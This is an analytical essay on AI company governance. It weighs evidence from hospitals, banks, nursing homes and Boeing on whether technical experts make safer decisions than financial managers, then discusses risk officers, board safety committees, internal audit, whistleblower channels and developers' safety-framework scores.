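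Roberto Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies with social purposes at Harvard Law School. In an interview described in Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, he discussed what would make a company's commitment to safety last even when it clashed sharply with profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing leaves it "wiggle room" on its mission.

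By Tallarita's standard, the trust's right to elect directors looks fairly durable. It is written into the charter and does not expire, and public shareholders cannot vote it away. Anthropic's promises about particular models have proved easier to change. Its first safety policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models become more powerful than its safeguards can handle, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. Some employees reportedly compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast to sail past the sirens.

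By 2026 Anthropic had replaced that policy with one that gives more weight to what its rivals do. The trust existed throughout, but it is unclear whether the trustees agreed with the change or could have prevented it. When the company delayed part of its work in November 2026, Amodei announced the decision. He and his co-founders could disappoint investors because they had enough votes, and they would have been equally free to continue the work.

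## Do technical experts make safer decisions than financial managers?

Amodei and his co-founders understand AI far better than Anthropic's shareholders do, which may make their decisions safer. There are too few frontier AI companies to test this, and most are young. But researchers have compared hundreds of banks, hospitals and nursing homes, and a failure at the aircraft maker Boeing is well documented.

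People who contrast engineers with financiers often fail to distinguish a company's owners, directors and managers. An engineer can run a company for owners who want quick returns, and bankers can oversee a charity. Three studies each examine one of these groups. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examines the professions of hospital chief executives. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) examines how many bank directors had a background in finance. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines nursing homes bought by private-equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

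| Setting | What differed | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked American hospitals, 2009 | The chief executive's profession | 100 hospitals in each of three specialties | Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index |
| American banks and similar firms, 2003–2008 | The share of financial experts among independent directors | Between 193 and 322 firms a year | One standard deviation more expertise went with a further 5% drop in share returns during the crisis, when the average drop was 40% |
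| American for-profit nursing homes, 2000–2017 | Whether a private-equity fund owned the home | 4.2 million short-stay patients; funds bought 1,674 of about 12,400 homes | Mortality was 11% higher in homes the funds owned |

### Managers' professions

The hospital study is the most encouraging for people who want engineers in charge of AI companies. Goodall used a magazine's hospital rankings for cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. Doctors ran 51 of the top 100 cancer hospitals, but only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals nationwide. Cancer hospitals run by doctors scored 31.6 on average, against 23.6 for the rest. The number of beds did not explain the gap, and the pattern held when Goodall left out hospitals that appeared in more than one ranking.

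The index only partly measures safety. Death rates make up about a third of the score and a separate patient-safety measure makes up 5%. The rest includes staffing, equipment and the hospital's reputation among doctors, so a hospital can score well partly because doctors admire it.

Hospitals that were already good may also have preferred to hire doctors as chief executives. Goodall acknowledges this and says the study does not prove that doctors make better leaders. Even if the whole effect were real, the chief executive's profession would explain only about 9% of the variation in cancer scores.

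Boeing is a harder case for the idea that technical experts make safer decisions than financial managers. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to a popular account, Boeing had been a company of engineers until its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which managers who cared about the share price took over.

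Boeing's record partly fits the view that technical experts make safer decisions. James McNerney, who had an MBA and had come from General Electric and 3M, was chief executive when Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. The company badly wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. But Dennis Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer who had spent his career at Boeing, was in charge when regulators certified the MAX and when the two crashes happened. He kept the MAX flying after the first crash.

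Some less senior staff did see the danger. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who carried out safety checks on the government's behalf reported possible undue pressure. Boeing might well have built a safer aircraft if these people had been able to stop work on it. This is a reason to care about which engineers have authority, but it provides little evidence about whether the chief executive should be an engineer.

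### Directors' knowledge

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed in September 2021 (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that early stage, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular time to discuss it, and that managers had no duty to report safety problems to the directors. They also alleged that after the first MAX crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

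Boeing's board included directors with technical experience, among them a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines and a former head of Continental Airlines. They would probably have asked good questions about MCAS if the subject had come before them in time. But safety was missing from the board's agenda, and a director could have noticed that without knowing anything about aircraft.

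The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Bank boards offer a broader test of how directors' knowledge affects their decisions. Finance is a bank's core technology, so a financial expert on its board is in some ways more like an AI researcher on Anthropic's board than a banker on Anthropic's board. After the 2008 crisis, many reformers blamed directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, only two of the twelve independent directors counted as financial experts when the crisis began.

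Minton and colleagues found that large banks with more financial experts held less capital to absorb losses and had more volatile share prices. These banks did somewhat better in 2006 but lost more in the crisis. The result for large banks held under every set of controls, but across the whole sample the link with share returns disappeared once the researchers controlled for property loans, mortgage-backed securities and deposits.

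One explanation is that directors who understand a bank's incentives and feel loyal to its shareholders will favour more risk, because shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble while deposit insurance and government rescues cover part of the loss from a bad one. A less knowledgeable board might have been more cautious because it did not see the opportunity. Minton and colleagues, in a 2011 summary, also considered the alternative explanation that experts were comfortable with complex products.

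Either explanation is a reason to doubt that AI researchers would make a board cautious. The public would suffer most of the harm from a serious AI accident, much as taxpayers bore part of the cost of failed banks. A director who understood a model well and cared mainly about the company's value might see more clearly how much the company could gain from a risky release.

However, the study cannot show that the experts caused the losses. Banks that already took more risks may have recruited directors who favored doing so. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they could not compare banks whose boards had changed at random with other banks.

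Their definition of expertise was also broad. It included finance chiefs of ordinary companies, business professors and professional investors, and only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers. Fernandes and Fich, who measured directors' years of banking experience instead, got very different results. Someone who knows about finance in general may not know how a bank fails, just as a director who has run a software company may know little about how to test an AI model.

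Evidence from Germany supports the warning about expertise but makes the explanation less certain. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 and found that those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Customers own cooperative banks, so loyalty to shareholders seeking profit is a less obvious cause. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

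In the American study, companies with a larger share of independent directors on their boards had lower risk. This is a reason to ask whether a technically expert director at an AI company also depends on management for her job or income.

Recent research on directors who understand AI mostly measures profit. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that companies whose boards were knowledgeable about digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors, so the directors may not have caused the difference. More importantly for safety, a company can earn a high return on equity while leaving dangerous risks to other people, as banks did before 2008. A study of directors' expertise and safety would need to compare accidents, product recalls or security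 breaches.

### Owners' incentives

The nursing-home study has the strongest design of the three because it does the most to separate the effect of ownership from other differences between homes. After a private-equity purchase, homes admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm in a simple comparison. That comparison shows an increase of only about 2% in the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days.

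Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by using the distance between patients' homes and nursing homes. People usually choose a nursing home near where they live, so whether a private-equity fund owns the nearest one has little to do with how sick they are. Comparing patients on that basis gave the 11% figure, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred.

Staffing explains part of the result. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and avoid infection, spent 3% fewer hours per patient each day. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and quality held up better for the sickest patients. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled.

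Funds that specialised in health care were responsible for much of the decline in nursing home quality, even though they presumably knew more about the industry than other investors did. They may have used that knowledge to find savings that patients and their families would not notice.

Gupta and colleagues compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so their result concerns private equity's unusually strong incentives rather than profit-seeking in general. The funds also chose which homes to buy, so their effect on a randomly chosen home might differ. Other researchers have found that private-equity homes did at least as well as others during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the funds increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition.

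Some of the conditions that made nursing homes dangerous also exist in AI. Patients could not easily judge the quality of their care, and the government provided an average of 75% of a home's revenue, so a home's income depended less on pleasing patients. People harmed by an AI model may never have chosen to use it. But a private-equity fund controls the homes it buys, while most investors in AI companies cannot choose the board.

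The decline in quality was concentrated in homes with larger financial liabilities, so debt may be the more useful comparison. An engineer given control of a company with computing bills as large as Anthropic's would still have to pay them.

In these studies, the evidence that owners' incentives can harm people is stronger than the evidence that a chief executive's profession can protect them. The studies also suggest that knowledge may make directors more effective at pursuing whatever goal they already have. An AI company would therefore need directors who understand a model and would lose little by delaying it.

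### What the technical founders said in September 2026

Technical people lead several AI companies, so the conduct of those companies partly tests whether technical experts make safer decisions. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

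Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Finance-oriented owners did not control the board at any of the four companies, yet the technical leaders still helped to create a pace they considered too fast. This casts doubt on the idea that technical leaders would be more careful if financiers did not interfere.

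Their explanation was competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only its own work. A company that stopped alone could lose years of progress while its rivals built the same systems. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, including profit, rivalry with China and opposition from President Trump.

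Financial owners also contribute to the pressure to move fast, because AI companies compete for capital as well as customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that the investors behind such deals are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. This probably overstates investors' power, since Anthropic delayed some work in November and its share price rose. The founders also chose to raise that money and sign those contracts.

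#### Can one company slow down?

An example shows when it matters who is in charge. Suppose racing ahead is worth $50 billion to an AI company, and slowing down alone would cut the chance of a disaster by four percentage points.

1. An investor who owned the whole company, worth $1 trillion, and cared only about her own money would avoid an expected loss of $40 billion by slowing down. That is less than $50 billion, so she would race.
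2. A founder who also counted harm to the public, and put the cost of the disaster at $10 trillion, would avoid an expected loss of $400 billion. He should slow down.
3. Now suppose a rival would build the same model a few weeks later, so that slowing down alone would cut the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. The founder's expected saving falls to $10 billion, and he would race too.

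In this example, replacing the investor with a public-spirited founder helps only if the company's own choice really affects the danger. People who blame owners and people who blame competition disagree mainly about whether it does.

The argument is weakest for the company in front. If its rivals are six months behind, its decision to wait affects the danger more than the same decision by the company in fourth place would. Amodei himself argued, when discussing agreements between countries, that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". The same could be true of a company with a comfortable lead. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

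The leaders' statements therefore support the view that competition makes a large, lasting slowdown difficult. They are a much weaker excuse for failing to take smaller precautions, such as testing a model for a few more weeks before release.

### Objections to giving engineers the last word

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting him and his industry police themselves. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that bound everyone could help the leading company stay ahead, even if Amodei's concern were completely sincere.

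#### Money and ambition

Ordinary engineers can have a similar conflict of interest. A researcher with $5 million of shares in her employer would lose $500,000 if a delay reduced the share price by 10%. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff took Altman's side while a sale of their shares was pending, although they had other reasons.

Defenders of the engineers can reply that investors have the same conflict of interest and know less. If both groups gain from a release, it is better to consult the one that can recognise a bad test. This is a good reason to prefer engineers to investors, but it does not make either group a suitable final judge.

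Another reply is that some researchers have put their beliefs ahead of their income. Coxon left the industry altogether. But when the people most worried about the risk resign, they are no longer there when the company makes its next decision. Some worried researchers do stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

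Many engineers would want to build powerful AI even without extra pay for success. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, later said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it. Amodei has a more personal motive, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which gives him an honourable reason to hurry.

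Ambition can also make people careful, since an engineer whose model causes a disaster will lose the reputation she has worked for. But while a company can reduce safety staff's interest in the share price by paying them in cash, it has no equivalent way to remove their interest in the work, since almost everyone who becomes an expert in building frontier models has chosen to build them.

#### Disagreement among experts

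Giving engineers the final say also requires someone to choose the engineers. Hubinger's estimate concerns human extinction and Christiano's concerns a loss of control over AI, so the two are hard to compare. Many other researchers think the danger is much smaller. If the chief executive chooses the experts, she can influence the decision without overruling anyone.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how rocket launches are controlled: each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. The controllers don't have to settle who is right, but this rule has a drawback that depends on how reliable the experts are.

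Suppose ten reviewers work independently, and each has a 50% chance of spotting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 90% |
| Any of the ten can stop a release | About 0.1% | About 35% |

The second rule blocks almost every dangerous model, but also about two-thirds of the safe ones. Real reviewers would catch fewer dangerous models, because people who trained together and read the same test results tend to miss the same things. Expertise in machine learning isn't enough to decide whether the extra protection is worth the lost products, because that depends on how bad an accident would be and how much good the safe models would do.

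#### Who may impose a risk on everyone?

The most basic objection to putting engineers in charge would remain even if they were unselfish and always agreed. A decision to release technology that could harm people around the world is made for those people, and being right about the technology does not give anyone permission to make it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should be in charge because they know more.

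The same objection applies to a group of companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised the idea of a few powerful companies from one country agreeing on common standards and limits. Huamani and Chan reported that he said publicly that such important rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and could be hurt by their rules, but his point about who authorised them to write the rules is still fair.

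Supporters of expert control can reply that public authorities are imperfect representatives too. An American regulator answers to American voters, but a dangerous model could hurt people in Indonesia or Brazil. Voters may know little about AI, and governments can take years to act. Anthropic's survey found that Americans trust independent experts with AI more than they trust their own government.

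Delay can also cause deaths, so stopping is not automatically safe. If Amodei is right about medicine, a public body that blocked useful models for years would impose a risk on patients who had no more say than the potential victims of an accident. But this does not show that the company should make the choice, since patients did not appoint the company to speak for them either.

### Judging evidence and accepting risk

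A partial answer is to split the decision between technical experts and a public authority. The experts would judge how likely a model is to cause harm and how good the evidence is, and the authority would decide how much risk people should have to accept.

Commercial aviation already works roughly this way. Under American guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit reflects a public judgment about safety, and engineers must show that a particular design meets it. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing.

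The 737 MAX illustrates why setting a public safety standard can never be fully separated from the engineering judgment of whether a design meets it. Boeing rated certain MCAS failures as less than catastrophic partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct them within seconds. That assumption made the standard much easier to meet, even though the standard itself stayed the same. Boeing had a financial interest in the assumption, because a more demanding one might have led to a redesign or more pilot training.

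Scientists also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester who calls a model safe after 50 failed attempts to misuse it has decided that the remaining chance of error is tolerable, even if she considers this a technical conclusion. A public authority would therefore need to say how strong the evidence must be, as well as how much danger it would accept. It would also need its own experts to notice when a conclusion depended too heavily on an assumption.

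AI also lacks aviation's long record of flights and accidents. An engineer can estimate a part's failure rate from years of use, but nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system that way, because it has never happened. When competent people's estimates range from well below 1% to more than 10%, a limit of one in a thousand would give little guidance. The authority might have to specify which tests a company must run and what it must do if the results are unclear.

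In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". He set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps for his own company. For now, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much risk is acceptable.

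## How can a company give competent staff and directors authority over safety?

The executives who accept risk on the public's behalf also run the businesses that gain from a release. A company can make it harder for them to ignore its experts without changing who owns it. Most listed companies, and banks in particular, already separate the people who make a product from the people who check it. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should copy this practice before they invent something new.

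### Builders, checkers and auditors

Companies usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the *three lines* model. The first group builds and sells the product and manages its everyday risks. The second advises the first, monitors it and challenges its decisions. The third, internal auditors, tells the board how far it can trust the work of the other two.

The table applies the model to an AI company and adds a board safety committee.

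| Body | What it sees | What it can stop | Who can overrule it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, product managers and staff who run routine tests | Everything about their own model | Their own work | Their managers | They want the launch to succeed |
| Risk officer and safety specialists who build no models | Test results, release plans, incidents | Nothing, or a release if she has a veto | The chief executive, or only the board | The chief executive may control her job and pay |
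| Internal auditors, including AI specialists | Any record, meeting or employee | Nothing | Nobody can change their findings, but the board can ignore them | Too few people know both auditing and AI |
| Board safety committee of non-executive directors | Reports from the risk officer and the auditors | Training, release or internal use | The full board, or a shareholder who can replace directors | Its members work part-time |

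AI companies often blur these roles. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Since the officer helps make them, someone else would have to challenge them.

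### A risk officer who reports to the board

American rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis require large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The officer must report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with assessing the bank's risks objectively.

Research on banks gives some support to this design. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, had better share returns during the financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had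 fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

Cautious banks may simply be more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, which could explain these results. Still, large banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the crisis, so expertise seems to have helped more when it belonged to someone whose job was to check risk.

A legal requirement does not guarantee that the arrangement works. Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent risk officer for roughly the last eight months of 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the directors had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held managers to account.

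At an AI company, the risk officer would need to see test plans as well as results, since a weak test can produce a reassuring score. The board should also have to approve her appointment, pay and dismissal. Otherwise, a chief executive who dislikes her advice can replace her.

### Directors with the right expertise

A risk officer's access to the board does little good if no director understands what she says. Congress tried to solve a similar problem with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, includes a financial expert, and to explain why if it does not.

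The SEC first proposed a definition of an expert based closely on accounting and auditing experience, but widened it after companies complained that too few people would qualify. A director can now qualify by having supervised the people who prepared a company's accounts, so many former chief executives count as experts.

That change probably weakened the rule. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 directors who joined audit committees before the rule took effect. Share prices tended to rise when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react when the member was an expert only in the broader sense. Agrawal and Chadha (2005) found that companies were less likely to have to correct their published accounts if an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or audit committee. Neither study tested the law, and well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts.

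Large American banks face a stricter requirement. An independent director must chair their risk committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. There is less evidence on whether this rule has made banks safer.

An AI company that wanted to copy these rules should define expertise by the task, such as having "designed or directly supervised tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities". Very few directors at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX would meet that definition, whereas "experience in technology" would cover most of Meta's board. Two such experts would be better than one, because a lone expert can be wrong without anyone else on the board noticing. Qualified directors would be hard to find, since many people with this experience work for AI companies or own shares in them.

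The committee would also need its own staff, and would need to receive the risk officer's full report early enough to ask for another test. Among the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored well on board oversight. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or risk committee.

Even a strong committee has limited power over a founder who controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg could replace any Meta director who blocked a model, but he could not easily do it quietly, because a listed American company must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run. A respected safety expert could therefore embarrass the company by resigning over a reckless decision, even if they could not prevent it.

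### Internal audit

The risk officer tells the board how dangerous a model is, and the chief internal auditor tells the board whether the risk officer's method of assessing that danger was sound.

Suppose the risk officer reports that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor would ask who chose the tests, whether anyone had left out an inconvenient one, and how well laboratory results predict what happens in the real world. The auditor might sit in when staff interpret the scores, and would compare the final report with the original data, which could catch mistakes like the one in Anthropic's survey summary. The auditor would then report to the board and check whether the company had fixed any problems.

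Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three subjects for such an audit:

- the model, including whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards work;
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft;
- the company's decision-making, including who can approve a release or override an objection.

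Model audits are the most direct but also the most expensive, and new ways of attacking a model can quickly make them outdated. Audits of decision-making are cheaper, stay useful for longer and need little knowledge of machine learning. An ordinary corporate auditor could check whether an executive overrode the risk officer and recorded a reason. Audit is therefore one part of AI safety where people with a finance background could be useful immediately.

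Deciding when to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that AI companies made a major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three models in a row. They discuss quarterly audits and rapid reviews as alternatives, though these would interrupt staff more often. A company could also employ a chief auditor and hire outside specialists for technical work. This would help with the shortage of skills, but each additional person with access to a model's internal details makes a leak more likely.

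Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can influence auditors informally, and that audits may delay releases by weeks or months. He cites research from other industries that links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but nobody has yet shown that internal audit makes an AI company safer.

### Dissent and pay

Auditors cannot attend every meeting, so they depend partly on staff willing to tell them that something is wrong. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because internal auditors do not report to the executives a whistleblower may be complaining about. Staff could also share sensitive technical details with the auditors without making them public.

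The person who receives a complaint matters more than the promise of anonymity. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its reporting policy, under which staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises anonymity and protection from retaliation under a new protocol, but every report will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team. An engineer who thought the Chief AI Officer had broken the rules would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it, even with legal protection against being fired.

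An internal channel also cannot stop a release by itself. A company could pause a launch for a few days whenever someone complains to the board's safety committee, but staff might then use complaints to fight ordinary product disputes. A sensible compromise would be to let the chief auditor decide whether a complaint is serious enough to justify a pause.

Pay can undermine all of these arrangements. A test manager who gets a $200,000 bonus if a model launches by 30 June has a strong reason not to ask for another month of testing. European banking law requires banks to pay risk managers and other control staff independently of the results of the units they oversee. An AI company could do the same by paying safety staff mainly in cash and rewarding them for finding problems or making forecasts that later prove accurate. It should not give them bonuses for a year without incidents, because that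 would reward them for not reporting one.

There is little direct evidence on how such pay rules would work at an AI company. They would also leave the chief executive's own incentives unchanged unless the board removed release dates from the executive bonus plan.

### How current developers score

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest on governance, with 49%, ahead of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 38%, and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median was 20%.

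| Practice | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Named people who own each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere at 10% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0% |
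| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies at 10% or less |

Most developers had written down how they would make a decision, but few had given anyone an independent role from which to challenge it. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each item would score 75%, so developers could close most of the gap without waiting for new science.

The scores measure published promises rather than conduct. Google has long experience of corporate governance and may do much more internally than DeepMind's 12% score reflects. A smaller company can also promise a great deal while its models are too weak for those promises to be tested. The benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and other experts might weight its items differently.

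Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 306 earlier commitments that developers had materially changed and found that 75% of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. AI models did much of the study's coding, and no second person checked it independently. The most recent revisions vary a lot, as the next table shows. Its last column gives Zhu's counts for the whole framework, not only for governance.

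| Company | Latest framework | Who decides on a release | Commitments weakened, strengthened and added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | 6, 10 and 11 |
| Meta | April 2026 | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | 11, 13 and 57 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Senior executives chosen for the task, under the 2025 version | 9, 4 and 8 |
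| xAI | June 2026 | Unclear under the 2025 version; Musk can decide as chief executive of its parent | 24, 10 and 10 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows an external release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after a governance function accepts the remaining risk. This function is presumably the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) names as the body that approves DeepMind's models. An earlier version of the framework named three councils, so outsiders now know less about who would have to refuse a release. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new section on governance as thin.

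Meta is much clearer about who is responsible. The Chief AI Officer and a director who works under that officer assign each model's risk level together. Either can ask for more tests, demand safeguards or approve a model, although another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired to lead its new AI laboratory, so the job combined building models with approving them. The company also says it uses "lines of defense" and has a team that periodically reviews its risk management. Meta would probably score higher today than it did in 2025, but it does not promise that the review team reports to the board.

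Microsoft requires a model to have a low or medium risk rating after safeguards, and has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, which is a modest version of the separation that Schuett recommends.

xAI's record shows how uneven a set of promises can be. In 2025 it scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up but only 10% for its release rules. Zhu found no published explanation for any of its framework revisions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than governance, moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

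### A release with inconclusive tests

The difference between advice and authority matters most when competent people can interpret the same evidence differently. For example, a company might plan to release a model on Friday. The model scores just below the danger threshold on the company's automated biology test. In a small trial, 5 of 12 novices using the model complete a difficult laboratory plan, compared with 2 of 12 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 19% of the time.

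A larger trial would take six weeks and cost the company $600 million in lost profit. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would cause an expected $20 billion of harm, and the trial would have an 80% chance of revealing the danger. The risk officer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, and the chief executive puts it at 2%.

1. If the risk officer is right, the trial would prevent an expected $1.6 billion of harm (10% of 80% of $20 billion). That is more than the delay costs, so the company should wait.
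2. If the chief executive is right, the trial would prevent only $320 million of harm. Releasing the model would be reasonable even for someone who counted harm to the public in full.
3. The two options are equally good at 3.75%, and the evidence does not clearly put the risk on either side of that figure.

The chief executive also has a reason to prefer his own estimate. If lawsuits and lost business would make the company pay for a tenth of any harm, the trial would save it only $160 million, even using the risk officer's estimate of 10%.

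#### The officer may advise

She recommends waiting. The chief executive points out that the automated test result was below the threshold, and releases the model on Friday. Directors may not learn about the disagreement until their next meeting. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position, except that the board's committee can intervene if it learns of a disagreement in time.

#### The chief executive must answer in writing

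The officer sends her objection to him and to the board's safety committee on Monday. He cannot release the model until he has replied with his own estimate and the evidence for it. He now has to explain to directors who understand the subject why his estimate is 2% rather than 10%.

He may find it easier to compromise, for example by selling the model only to vetted customers while the larger trial runs. If that preserved 60% of the profit, the six weeks would cost $240 million instead of $600 million. But he could still release the model to everyone. His lawyers might also write a bland reply, because shareholders who sue can often obtain board papers. The rule works only if the committee has time to read the reply and can act on it.

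#### The officer may veto

The model stays inside the company until the trial ends or the board overrules her. If the model is dangerous, the company will probably find out before any customer uses it. But if the chief executive was right, the company will have spent $600 million to avoid an expected $320 million of harm.

An officer with a veto may use it too often, because people will blame her for an accident but few will thank her for a product that arrived on time. If the chief executive can dismiss her, she may never use it. The board also needs a quick way to settle disputes over a veto. It could limit each veto to two weeks and require the safety committee to vote on it within that time, with written reasons if the committee overrules her.

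For a model that runs on the company's own servers, a written answer and a limited release may be enough, because the company can withdraw access if the larger trial goes badly. The company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the officer should have the veto when it plans to do so.

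## What can outside experts and regulators add?

A risk officer with a veto still works for the company, which can change her job. Outside experts could give directors and shareholders a second opinion on evidence they cannot assess themselves. A regulator can also punish a company that ignores a danger. Outside experts and regulators both depend on information that the company holds.

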